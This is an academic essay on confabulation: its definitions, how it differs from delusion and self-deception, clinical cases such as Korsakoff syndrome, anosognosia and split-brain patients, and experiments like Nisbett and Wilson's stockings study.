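# Confabulation and the rational obligation to know one's own mind

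## What confabulation is, and three things "reason" can mean

People confabulate when they sincerely report something false or ill-grounded. Neurologists first used the word for the invented memories of certain patients. Psychologists and philosophers now also apply it to healthy people, particularly those who misreport why they believe, prefer or do something. Suppose Mara has just voted for the second of two proposals at a meeting, and a colleague asks her why. "The budget was more realistic," she says, and she means it. In fact the two budgets were identical, and Mara hadn't thought about either before she voted. She tends to favour whatever she heard last, and would have voted for the other proposal if the order had been reversed.

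Most researchers would say that Mara confabulates. They agree less about what makes her answer a confabulation.

### Three definitions and two test cases

The oldest definition of confabulation equates it with false memory. Hirstein, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, traces it to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who wrote of *Konfabulationen* in patients with severe amnesia in the early 1900s. On this definition, a confabulation must be false, be a report, and concern a memory. Hirstein finds problems with each condition. Researchers have counted pointing and drawing as confabulation, so it need not be a verbal report. Amnesic patients make up many of their stories on the spot, without drawing on any memory, and a paralysed patient who blames arthritis for his motionless arm is not misremembering anything. The falsity condition has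 trouble with answers that are true by chance. If a patient who has named the wrong day four times running says "Tuesday" on the fifth attempt, and it happens to be Tuesday, it would be strange to conclude that he stopped confabulating for that answer.

A second definition requires that a confabulation be false, but not that it involve memory. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker 2017) collects several versions. One, by Turnbull and colleagues, defines confabulations as manifestly incorrect opinions that a patient holds despite clear evidence. The neuropsychologist Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying" captures the general idea. The definition covers Mara and the paralysed patient, but Hirstein points out that it also risks covering everyone who makes an innocent mistake.

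Hirstein's own definition gives up falsity altogether. A person confabulates that p, where p is any claim, if and only if:

1. the person claims that p (pointing and drawing count as claiming);
2. she believes it;
3. her thought that p is ill-grounded, meaning roughly that it lacks proper support;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know this;
6. she is confident that p.

The definitions give different results in two kinds of case. One is a report that is true by luck, such as the patient's "Tuesday". In *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, Murray and Finocchiaro give another example. A patient with Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close to her, says that her son is an impostor, and by chance he is. Under the two definitions that require falsity, she is not confabulating. Under Hirstein's, she is, because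 she has no evidence of the replacement. His verdict seems right, since she would have said the same thing if the man had been her son.

The other case is a false report based on good evidence. A man says his parcel came on Monday. He is relying on the date stamped on the delivery slip, but the courier had set the stamp wrongly. Under the false-belief definition he is confabulating, and the same is true under the false-memory definition if he thinks he remembers the day. Under Hirstein's definition he has only made a mistake, because a dated slip is a good ground for his claim. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* gives a further argument against including falsity in the definition, which is that the same confabulatory process can produce an accurate or an inaccurate representation. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, also prefers ill-groundedness to falsity as the criterion,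 while granting that most confabulations are false.

Bernecker argues that ill-groundedness doesn't distinguish confabulation from memory either, because some genuine memories lack justification and some confabulations have it. He thinks the difference lies in their causal history. When someone really remembers, what she now seems to remember depends on how she represented things in the past, so a different past representation would have led to a different seeming memory. Confabulation lacks that dependence. Bernecker's theory concerns only memory, but something like it fits Mara. Her answer does not depend on what moved her, and she would probably have cited the budget whether she had been swayed by the order of the speakers or the cut of a presenter's jacket.

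### The limits of a purely epistemic definition

Hirstein's epistemic conditions describe confabulation by its relation to belief, evidence and knowledge, and leave its causes open. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, see why this approach is attractive. Confabulation occurs in many clinical conditions and in healthy people, the impairments behind it probably have different neural bases, and no single theory explains how it arises. The cases may have only surface features in common.

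They nevertheless have two complaints. The first is that existing epistemic accounts do not give sufficient conditions. In *Psychiatric Classification and Diagnosis. Delusions and Confabulations*, Bortolotti applies Hirstein's list to a stroke patient who says that she is clapping while her paralysed left arm lies still, and to a shopper who picks a garment because of its position but says the reason was its colour. Both meet the conditions, so the list does not show what is pathological about the patient. The list may also be too broad in another way. Bortolotti mentions the belief that full moons cause accidents as an ordinary belief with many of the faults of a delusion. Someone who confidently asserts it on poor evidence, and should know better, seems to meet all six of Hirstein's conditions, though few people would call this confabulation. The second complaint is that a definition made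 up entirely of faults leaves out anything useful that confabulation does. Bortolotti and Cox suggest that it may give people some control over their own mental life, and so help them to build or preserve a sense of self.

The word "should" in the fifth condition is also a problem. Murray and Finocchiaro note that Hirstein means it functionally, as when we say that a car in perfect order should move down the road. That sense fits a damaged brain much better than it fits Mara, whose brain need not be damaged. If "should" instead expresses a demand on her as a thinker, she has to be able to meet it, and The Brains Blog's *Confabulatory explanations* argues that healthy confabulators often cannot. Introspection does not reveal that an item's position swayed a choice; people learn of such effects by studying psychology. Their ignorance of the true explanation is therefore "faultless", even where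 they could have noticed that what they said was false. Mara could have checked that the budgets matched, but nobody could reasonably expect her to know that the running order decided her vote.

For explanations like hers, Bortolotti's later account in *Stranger than Fiction* is more useful than a general definition. On that account, confabulation requires that a person be ignorant of some key causes of her attitude or choice and make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. Often, but not always, the explanation also commits her to further ill-grounded beliefs. Mara, for example, now believes that one budget was more realistic. If it really had been, that belief would have been true, but her explanation would still have been a confabulation because the budget had nothing to do with her vote.

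### Neighbouring phenomena

Confabulation is easiest to distinguish from lying, because a liar does not believe what she says and Mara does. It differs from guessing in confidence, since someone who guesses will admit it if pressed, whereas Hirstein's confabulators are certain.

A person who cites a mistaken reason for a choice is making an ordinary error if that reason actually led to the choice. Suppose Mara had misread a figure, concluded that the second budget was more realistic and voted for the proposal for that reason. Her explanation of her vote would be correct, even though her belief about the budget was false. Bortolotti describes a similar case, in which a shopper chooses some stockings because she falsely believes they are the brightest, and Bortolotti counts the shopper's explanation as accurate and well-grounded.

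Confabulation is harder to distinguish from delusion. Bernecker, following the philosopher Dub, holds that delusions necessarily resist counter-evidence and confabulations do not, so presenting counter-evidence should tell them apart. Mara might well withdraw her answer if she were shown the two budgets side by side, whereas the Capgras patient keeps her belief even when her family proves who her son is. The test is rough. Turnbull and colleagues included resistance to evidence in their definition of confabulation, and The Brains Blog's *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* (2013) observes that superstitions and racist attitudes are also badly supported and hard to change. Delusion and confabulation also occur together, as when a Capgras patient defends her delusion by saying that the impostor's eyes are too close together.

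A self-deceived person believes something despite having good evidence that it is false. Hirstein, discussing the philosopher Alfred Mele, gives the example of a doctor who thinks he is healthy despite having symptoms he would read as cancer in anyone else. On Mele's account, a desire typically biases how the person handles the evidence, which suggests testing for self-deception by asking whether the person would still hold the belief if they didn't want it to be true. The doctor would presumably read his symptoms correctly if he had nothing to fear. Mara has no obvious stake in the budget, but Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people in her position do have a relevant desire and that their confabulation may be a form of self-deception. The boundary between confabulation and self-deception is therefore disputed.

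Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes the rationaliser, who primarily wants to justify what she did, from the confabulator, who primarily wants to explain it. In Jefferson's example, someone walks past a beggar in icy rain, then sees a friend stop and give him money. She could say that it was cold and her wallet was hard to reach, but that she turned out to be right, because he would have spent the money on drugs. This is rationalisation without confabulation, since she does not claim that the drugs were her motive. If she did claim this, she would be doing both at once. Jefferson thinks that she usually will, because it takes an odd detachment to admit that one did the right thing by accident. Some authors draw the line elsewhere. Murray and Finocchiaro report that the philosopher John Doris keeps "confabulation" for clinical cases and calls healthy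 people's faulty justifications "rationalization", a restriction that they reject.

### Provoked and spontaneous, clinical and everyday

Mara's confabulation was provoked, meaning that she gave it in answer to a question, whereas spontaneous confabulation comes unprompted. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this distinction to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dream-like spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory. Schnider (2003) treats the spontaneous kind as a distinct disorder that follows damage to the brain's anterior limbic structures, and adds that patients often act on their stories.

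Clinical confabulation results from brain damage or psychiatric disorder, and everyday confabulation occurs without either. In both, according to Bortolotti, the person lacks the information needed for a good answer, fills the gap with something plausible, and is sincere. The patient has lost memories, while the healthy person never had access to the causes in question. Keeling focuses on provoked, everyday confabulation about why people have their attitudes, and most of the philosophical argument about self-knowledge depends on cases of this kind.

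### Three senses of "reason"

In philosophy, an attitude is a mental state with a content, such as believing that it will rain or preferring one item to another. *Confabulating Reasons* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, 2019) distinguishes three things that asking for the reason for an attitude can mean. One of its examples, wanting a Coke after seeing a commercial, can be extended to show all three. Tom has a long night drive ahead. He sees a cola advertisement on television and finds that he wants a cola.

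A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or action. For example, the caffeine in a cola would help Tom stay awake at the wheel, so he has a normative reason to drink one, whether or not he has thought of it.

A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person actually has the attitude. Tom might want the cola because it would be cold and sweet. A motivating reason can be a poor one. If he wanted the cola because he thought it would cure his cold, that would be his motivating reason even though it gave no support to wanting the cola.

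A purely causal explanation cites something that produced the attitude without being the person's reason for it. The advertisement made Tom want a cola, but he does not regard having seen it as a point in the drink's favour. In Keeling's parallel case, someone believes that it will rain. The forecast may be their motivating reason, while their general trust in authority figures is a purely causal explanation of the belief.

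The word "purely" matters because motivating reasons are causes too, on what Bergamaschi Ganapini describes as the standard view. On that view, they are desires and beliefs that bring about an action or attitude in the right way. (Other philosophers take them to be facts, or considerations that the person treats as counting in favour of the action or attitude.) So finding an outside influence does not by itself show that a person had no motivating reason. The advertisement might have worked by making Tom think of something cold and sweet, and then "because it's cold and sweet" would be a true answer. Bortolotti raises the same possibility for experiments on shoppers, where an item's position might make it look brighter and shoppers might then choose it because it looks brighter.

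Now suppose that the advertisement alone made Tom want a cola, but when asked why he wants one, he says, "I need the caffeine for the drive." The thought has only just occurred to him. He has found a genuine normative reason and reported it as his motivating one. According to Keeling, people who confabulate in everyday life typically credit themselves with motivating reasons when only a purely causal explanation is true. This happens partly because "why?" can also be a request for a justification. If Tom took the question to mean "what is there to be said for a cola?", he answered well and did not confabulate. Mara's answer fails even as a justification for preferring one proposal, because the budgets were the same.

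### Being wrong about what one thinks and being wrong about why

A self-ascription is a statement or judgement that attributes a mental state, or a reason for one, to oneself. Tom is right that he wants a cola but wrong that he wants it because of the drive. Introspection, the direct awareness of one's own mind without inference from behaviour, may tell him accurately what he wants but not why he wants it. The same goes for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that others lack and that, on the traditional view, is more reliable than theirs. Tom may know better than anyone that he wants a cola, while a flatmate who saw him watch the advertisement may know better why.

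Bortolotti uses this difference to argue against philosophers who think confabulation threatens first-person authority, the deference that people normally give to a person's statements about her own mind. People who misreport the causes of a choice still know what they chose, and they endorse it. She argues that requiring them to know the mental processes behind it as well would set an implausibly high standard for self-knowledge, because only systematic research reveals influences such as implicit bias.

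The two kinds of error overlap, though. When Mara says that she voted for the proposal because its budget was more realistic, she implies that she believed this when she voted, which she did not. Her mistake about why she voted therefore includes a mistake about what she believed at the time. Jefferson accordingly says that people who confabulate about their past attribute emotions and beliefs to themselves that they did not have. But on Bortolotti's analysis, a person who confabulates often comes to hold the belief she cites, so by the time Mara has finished her sentence she does think the second budget more realistic. Anyone who argues from cases like hers that people are generally ignorant of their own minds must therefore show why errors about past reasons should cast doubt on reports of present attitudes.

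## Confabulation after brain damage

Patients with brain damage confabulate about far more than their reasons. Some are wrong about the year, the building they are in and what they did that morning, and some about whether their own arm has just moved. People whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain became famous for explaining their choices wrongly, much as Mara does. Writers on self-knowledge often treat these patients as a model for everyone else, so it matters how good the evidence about them is and how much they have in common with other patients who confabulate.

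### A technician and a psychiatrist

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. His doctors diagnosed Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) damages the brain and typically causes severe memory loss. Although it was the early 2000s, C said that it was 1976, that he was 42 and that Richard Nixon was President of the United States. At another point he said the President was "that jolly joker, Carter". After about ten weeks in hospital, he said he had been there for two days. He also said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every week.

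Many of these statements had once been true. C said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job three decades earlier. He also said that he had recently married a girl in Lancaster, though he had long been separated from his wife. Other statements are harder to place in any period of his life, such as his story of a job with chickens that involved "a sort of quality control of the beasts". He also gave answers when he should have said "I don't know", such as telling the examiners that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. His IQ was 90, against an estimated 101 before his illness, so a general collapse of intelligence does not explain his false statements.

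A similar condition can follow the rupture of an aneurysm, a weak bulge in a blood vessel wall, on the anterior communicating artery. This small artery lies beneath the frontal lobes, and bleeding from it can destroy tissue on their underside. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who became a patient in his clinic after such a rupture. She was convinced that she worked there, and repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. She kept doing this even though her surroundings gave her every reason to doubt her belief and the patients were never there. Her confabulation was spontaneous in the sense already explained. C mixed the two kinds, since many of his errors came only when someone asked him a question.

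### Denial of paralysis

The neurologist Babinski coined "anosognosia" in 1914 for two patients who seemed unaware that a stroke in the right half of the brain had paralysed their left side. According to the review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, the condition ranges from indifference to the paralysis to failing to acknowledge it at all, even when a doctor demonstrates it by asking the patient to clap. Some patients claim to have made movements they never made. In *Anosognosia in Parietal Lobe Syndrome* (1995), Ramachandran describes a woman much like the clapping patient in Bortolotti's example. She brought her right hand to the middle of her body, as if to meet the paralysed left one, and told him that she was clapping.

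Patients may also explain away the deficit. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* quotes Montaigne's retelling of a letter by Seneca about a woman who had suddenly gone blind without realising it. She kept asking her keeper to take her out, saying the house was dark. She had evidently noticed that she couldn't see anything and thought the dark house was the reason.

*Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* sets out several possible reasons why a patient fails to notice that her arm is paralysed. She may get no sensory feedback from the limb, and so no signal that it is weak. She may feel a phantom arm moving. Or she may have a wider cognitive impairment that prevents her from working out what has happened. Lost feedback and phantom sensations would explain why the thought "my arm moved" occurs to her, but not why she keeps it while she is looking at the arm and a doctor is telling her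 that it is lying still. Many people who have lost the feeling in a limb can tell whether it has moved by looking at it.

Babinski also wondered whether only damage to the right hemisphere produces the condition, a question that is still unsettled. The editorial *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* points to a bias in the evidence. Damage to the left hemisphere often causes aphasia, a loss of language, and a patient who cannot speak cannot easily deny a deficit, so researchers may have undercounted anosognosia after left-hemisphere damage.

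### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. The right hemisphere is the first to receive information about what appears to the left of the point a person is looking at, and it controls the fingers of the left hand. The left hemisphere is the first to receive information about what appears to the right, and it controls the fingers of the right hand and, in most people, speech. When the callosum is intact, information passes between the hemispheres almost immediately, but after the operation much of it stays in the hemisphere that received it.

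In the late 1970s the neuroscientists Gazzaniga and LeDoux used this arrangement to see how a patient would explain an action his silent right hemisphere had caused. They showed him a snow scene on his left, which reached only his right hemisphere, and a chicken's claw on his right, which reached only his left hemisphere. They then asked him to point to the pictures in front of him that went with what he had seen. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow, and his right hand to a chicken, which goes with the claw. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he replied without hesitation that it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga recounts the experiment in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998).

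Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew that this explanation was wrong because they had chosen which picture each hemisphere saw. The hemisphere controlling the left hand was shown only the snow scene, and the hemisphere producing the speech was shown only the claw, so the speaking hemisphere had no information about what had guided the left hand. It did know about the claw, could see the hand on the shovel, and had a general knowledge of farmyards. A single trial would not prove the explanation wrong, since a shovel really is useful in a chicken shed. The inference is convincing because each hand readily picked the match for its own hemisphere's picture, which would be hard to explain if the claw had been directing both.

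Gazzaniga attributed such answers to the "interpreter", a system in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for explanations of what the person does or experiences. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar episode with another patient, Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but what he said showed no insight into why.

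The patient's choice of the shovel differs from Mara's vote in one respect. Mara had no motivating reason for preferring the proposal she heard last, but the choice of the shovel had a sensible basis, since a shovel goes with snow. If the patient was still one person after the operation, he had a good reason for his choice but could not put it into words. If his two hemispheres had become two subjects, the one that spoke was explaining the other's choice as though it were his own. Keeling thinks that people who confabulate in everyday life typically cite a reason where the only explanation is purely causal, and the patient did not do this in either case.

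### How divided is a divided brain?

The chicken-shed answer came from a single patient, P.S., and Gazzaniga and his colleagues have reported similar answers from only a few others. That is partly because suitable patients are rare. The right hemisphere must understand the task well enough to make a choice that then needs explaining, and Gazzaniga came to think that his first three patients were unusual in having right hemispheres that could handle some language. De Haan and colleagues note that the field rests on decades of work with a relatively small group of patients, and that these patients differ because some surgeons cut only the corpus callosum while others also cut the smaller connections.

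Pinto and colleagues then challenged the textbook account, on which a patient should be unable to name what appears on the left, in *Split brain Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report that something had appeared on the left, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. Responding with the left hand, the right hand or in speech made no difference, even on trials where they felt confident. Oxford University Press (2017), in an article about the study, adds that the classic claim had rested on qualitative observation, which could not show whether the separation was absolute or just large.

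Pinto's group concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Critics, including Gazzaniga, replied that the hemispheres may have learned to exchange cues. An eye or facial movement too small for an onlooker to notice could signal to one hemisphere where the other had seen something. Gazzaniga had already found that apparent unity can be misleading. When he flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, a patient drew a bow and arrow, as if the brain had combined the two words. But when the words were "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky and a scraper instead of a skyscraper. Each hemisphere had added its own item to the drawing, and the bow and arrow only happened to form one picture.

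De Haan's co-authors include Pinto and some who disagree with him, so what they agree on carries some weight. They accept that the operation disrupts many kinds of integration, that all patients tested so far can detect and locate a stimulus anywhere in view, and that control of action often remains unified. This might be explained by connections below the cortex, each hemisphere's partial control of the arm on its own side, or cues passed between the hemispheres. They do not think the evidence can settle whether such a patient has one consciousness or two.

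More recent work partly returns to the earlier view. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave bedside tests to three patients with a complete cut and to one, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. They compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that required information to cross between hemispheres. For example, a blindfolded patient might feel an object and then name it. This is easy with the right hand, whose sensations go to the speaking hemisphere, but information from the left hand has to cross over. All three patients with a complete cut showed the classic disconnection. BT showed none, even in tests of touch and language that his remaining fibres were not thought to serve. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior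 callosal fibers*, found the same contrast in brain scans. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated after a partial cut, but a complete cut severely disrupted that coordination.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that how a patient responds hardly matters. But Bekir's group, which includes Gazzaniga, used few trials, so a failure to beat chance doesn't rule out a weak ability. Their patients with complete cuts had also had the operation only 6 to 34 months earlier, whereas many of the patients in older studies had had years to develop workarounds. A conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society also reports that some sensory and motor networks still looked integrated after a complete cut, even in patients whose behaviour showed disconnection.

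De Haan and colleagues suggest that early split-brain patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they saw something they couldn't identify or name. Perhaps P.S. had some faint verbal access to the snow. His chicken-shed explanation would still be false, because the claw did not guide his left hand, but such access would weaken the usual account of his error, that his speaking hemisphere could not have known better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone can fluently misexplain his own choice, but much poorer evidence that a dedicated "interpreter" was explaining the actions of a separate mind in the other hemisphere.

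### What goes wrong

Memory loss alone can't explain C's stories, as Kopelman's other patients show. F, a 47-year-old secretary, confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but stopped within about a month. When Kopelman's team tested her some months later, she had an IQ of 115 and a memory index below 50, on a scale where the average is 100. Her memory was still very poor, but she no longer made things up. Amnesia may leave gaps in a patient's memory, but something else must determine whether she fills them with stories or says that she doesn't know.

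Schnider thinks that patients who act on their confabulations lack a sense of whether a memory belongs to the present. On his theory, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the back of the underside of the frontal lobes, marks memories that have no bearing on current reality. The psychiatrist's memories of seeing patients were genuine, but without this marking they felt like that day's schedule.

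Schnider tested this by showing people a series of pictures and asking whether each one had already appeared in that series. On the first run, people could rely on familiarity. He then repeated the test with the same pictures. All of them were now familiar, so people had to sense whether they had seen a picture during this run or only in the previous one. Healthy people found the second run no harder, and amnesic patients who did not confabulate also did as well as before. Patients who confused reality gave far more false alarms, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. As individual patients recovered the ability to do the test, they also stopped confabulating and regained their orientation. In fourteen patients who confused reality, the lesions overlapped most in the region Schnider's theory identifies, and the same region became active when healthy people did the task.

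Schnider also has a hypothesis about how the region does this. When a signal stops bringing a reward, animals with damage there keep choosing it. Schnider's patients were as good as other amnesics at learning which of two faces would have a target on its nose, but they had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. Similarly, the psychiatrist never learned from failing to find her patients. Most of this evidence comes from Schnider's own group, but it is unusually specific and includes a test that tracks recovery.

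The theory fits C's job as a technician and his marriage, which were real memories placed in the wrong decade, but it does not obviously fit Monroe's father. In *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, La Corte, George and colleagues (2011) make the related proposal that confabulation is a disorder of awareness of things as part of one's own past, present or future. Their patient, TA, confabulated about his own life, the date, his whereabouts and his personal future, but not about impersonal facts. C was much the same, apart from a few slips. But an earlier patient of Kopelman's, AB, also confabulated about general knowledge, which should not happen if the fault lies only in one's sense of personal time. AB is not a clear counterexample, because she also had cancer, which Kopelman thinks may have made her confabulation more florid.

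The retrieval theory attributes confabulation to a faulty search of memory. To answer "What did you do last Christmas?" a person has to find the right period, look for an event and use one detail to reach the next. If the search goes badly, it turns up fragments of other Christmases. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* links this theory especially to provoked confabulation, where a question forces the patient to search. The theory predicts errors wherever an answer needs such effort, whether about oneself or about history, so it can account for AB's case. As one would expect of someone who cannot search well, C did very badly on a test of verbal fluency, in which one has to find as many words as possible beginning with a given letter. But a poor search explains only why the wrong answer comes up, not why the patient believes it.

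*Confabulation and Delusion* (Turner and Coltheart, 2010) therefore places the main fault in monitoring. On this account, everyone's mind constantly produces doubtful candidates for belief. An unconscious process normally tags these for a closer look, and a conscious process then evaluates them. If the tagging fails, a bad candidate arrives with no feeling of doubt, and the person has no reason to examine it. The theory is broad enough to cover memories, perceptions and beliefs about one's own body, and it explains why patients are so confident. It also fits F's recovery, since her answers could have improved because she had begun to reject bad candidates, even if her memory had not improved. But this breadth is also a weakness, because without an independent way to measure the tagging, "monitoring failed" comes close to restating that the patient believed something she should have doubted.

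Hirstein combines the two kinds of fault. In his account, a perceptual or memory system first produces something false, and then the frontal processes that should catch the error let it through. Lasting confabulation should therefore need both faults. An amnesic patient with good frontal checks would say that she doesn't remember, and a patient with poor checks but a sound memory would seldom produce a serious error to let through. Two patients whom Kopelman compared with C fit this account well. D had damage to both temporal lobes, which are essential for memory, and none to the frontal lobes. E had extensive damage to the medial frontal cortex and none to the temporal lobes. Neither confabulated. But two patients cannot establish a theory, and Schnider could reply that E's damage may have missed the small region that matters. The account also helps explain anosognosia, where lost feedback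 might produce the false belief and a failure of checking might preserve it. Split-brain patients are harder for it to explain, because the operation leaves the frontal lobes intact. Hirstein can answer that an intact check is useless when the information it needs is in the other hemisphere, but then both faults come from the same missing information, and the checking process itself is undamaged.

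The oldest explanation of anosognosia is motivational. Weinstein and Kahn regarded it as an unconscious defence against a catastrophe, and they interviewed patients' relatives for evidence. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, the relatives said that patients who denied their paralysis had been readier to deny problems before the stroke. But the relatives were looking back after the stroke, and the patients' current denial may have influenced what they remembered. Fotopoulou makes a more modest and more plausible claim in *The Affective Neuropsychology of Confabulation and Delusion* (2010). She argues that brain damage weakens the control of memory and belief, which gives wishes more influence over what patients say. If so, confabulations should on average be more pleasant than the truth, and independent raters judged one patient's false statements this way in an early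 case study by her group.

Only some of C's false stories are more pleasant than the truth. A recent wedding is nicer than a long separation, but a brother who has emigrated is hardly nicer than one who visits every week. Another patient, a young lawyer with encephalitis whom Schnider treated, searched desperately for files she thought she needed in court, and this belief gave her no comfort. Wishes may well affect which false story a patient tells, but cases like hers suggest that old habits can also determine the story without them.

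No single theory covers all four conditions. Schnider's theory has the best evidence, but it applies to the narrowest group of patients. For the rest, some version of the two-fault account seems most likely, in which the patient lacks information she needs for a good answer and nothing stops her from giving a bad one. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* tries to connect anosognosia directly with the split-brain cases by proposing that damage to the right hemisphere cuts off the left hemisphere's interpreter from information it needs. This idea is attractive, but it is uncertain whether such an interpreter exists.

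### What carries over to healthy people

Some confabulation occurs without brain damage. In *Two Types of Confabulation* (1987), Kopelman compared patients with healthy people and found that the errors patients made when recalling a story resembled those healthy people made after a much longer delay. He suggested that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory, and that spontaneous confabulation arises when a person with amnesia also has frontal damage. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* also notes that healthy people sometimes confabulate in experiments. Both points support Bortolotti's view that patients and healthy people fill gaps in a similar way. Both groups also draw on general knowledge and on things that used to be true or often are.

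Gazzaniga goes further, claiming that everyone has an interpreter. His evidence includes a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time, in random order. Always guessing "top" would be right 80 per cent of the time. People usually look for a pattern instead and are right only 68 per cent of the time, which is what they would get by guessing "top" on 80 per cent of trials and "bottom" on the rest (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere always guesses "top", while the left looks for a pattern, and when the experimenters ask for an explanation, the patient always has a theory. This is decent evidence that people look for order where there is none, but the theories are about a light, and it takes a further argument to show that people explain their own choices in the same way.

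The comparison with healthy people works much less well for the disorders of memory and bodily awareness. Healthy people make almost no errors on Schnider's picture test, and they don't walk out to meet patients they last treated years ago, as people with these disorders may. Mara's ability to check her answers, unlike theirs, is intact. She has had no occasion to use it, because nothing about her answer seemed odd to her and nobody at the meeting had reason to question it. P.S. was in much the same position when he saw his left hand on a shovel.

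## Experiments in which healthy people misreport why they chose

Gazzaniga and LeDoux controlled what each half of P.S.'s brain saw, but psychologists have no such control over a healthy person's choice. Some change one detail of a situation for part of a group, then check whether it affects people's choices even though they don't mention it in their explanations. Others let someone choose, secretly swap the thing he chose for the thing he rejected, and ask him why he chose the item he now has. By swapping items, psychologists can show that a particular person said something false, which they can rarely do by comparing groups.

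### Four identical pairs of stockings

The most famous of these studies, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), grew out of a failed attempt to sway shoppers by changing the smell of some garments. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that the position of the garments mattered. In one study, which they presented as a consumer survey, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns. In another, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. Each person said which pair was the best quality and then why they had chosen it.

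The further to the right a pair lay, the more people chose it. Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account gives the shares as 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent from left to right, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. The shoppers explained their choices by praising the knit, weave, sheerness, elasticity or workmanship, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have influenced them, virtually all of them said no, usually with a worried look, as if they thought they had misheard the question or the interviewer was mad.

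The shoppers' claims about the stockings were false, since no pair had a better knit than the others. But their account of why they chose could still be true, because, like Bortolotti's shopper, they may have chosen for a mistaken reason. To show that the knit was not the reason, Nisbett and Wilson rely on the difference in how often each position was chosen, which supports less than people often suppose. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen each pair. To get from that even split to the actual figures, at least 11 people would have to switch to a pair further to the right. Position may have swayed many more than 11, but the figures can be explained without that, and nobody can show that position settled any particular shopper's choice.

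In a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences, the psychologists Newell and Shanks argued that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She will tend to end up with a pair on the right, but only because she reached it late. Her choice at each step depends directly on a comparison between two pairs, so she can reasonably say that position didn't influence her. Newell and Shanks think researchers testing awareness should ask about the factor that directly drove the choice, which the stockings experimenters did not do. They also think researchers should ask soon after the choice and use a measure sensitive enough to pick up whatever the person knows.

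Their objection works well against the denials but less well against the praise for the knit, because no pair had a better knit for a shopper following this rule to discover. She might have imagined one, in which case the imagined difference really would have influenced her choice, but Nisbett and Wilson did not test for this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision, when its proper object is the process of deciding. The philosopher Constantine Sandis also thinks that psychologists fail to distinguish between the different things a person may be explaining.

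### Influences that people miss, and influences they imagine

Nisbett and Wilson also described a study in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". The word pairs doubled the average frequency of the answers they hinted at, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide". When the researchers asked why, students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason.

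This experiment also shows that the students' reports were inaccurate overall, without showing which students were wrong. If 10 per cent of people give an answer without a hint and 20 per cent give it with one, about half of those who gave it after the hint would have done so anyway. A student in that half who says "My mother uses Tide" may be right about the reason. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. But the number who agreed did not match the number the hints could have affected. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported one as the hint could have affected.

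People also made the opposite mistake of citing an influence that had almost no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing it changed readers' ratings of the passage's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

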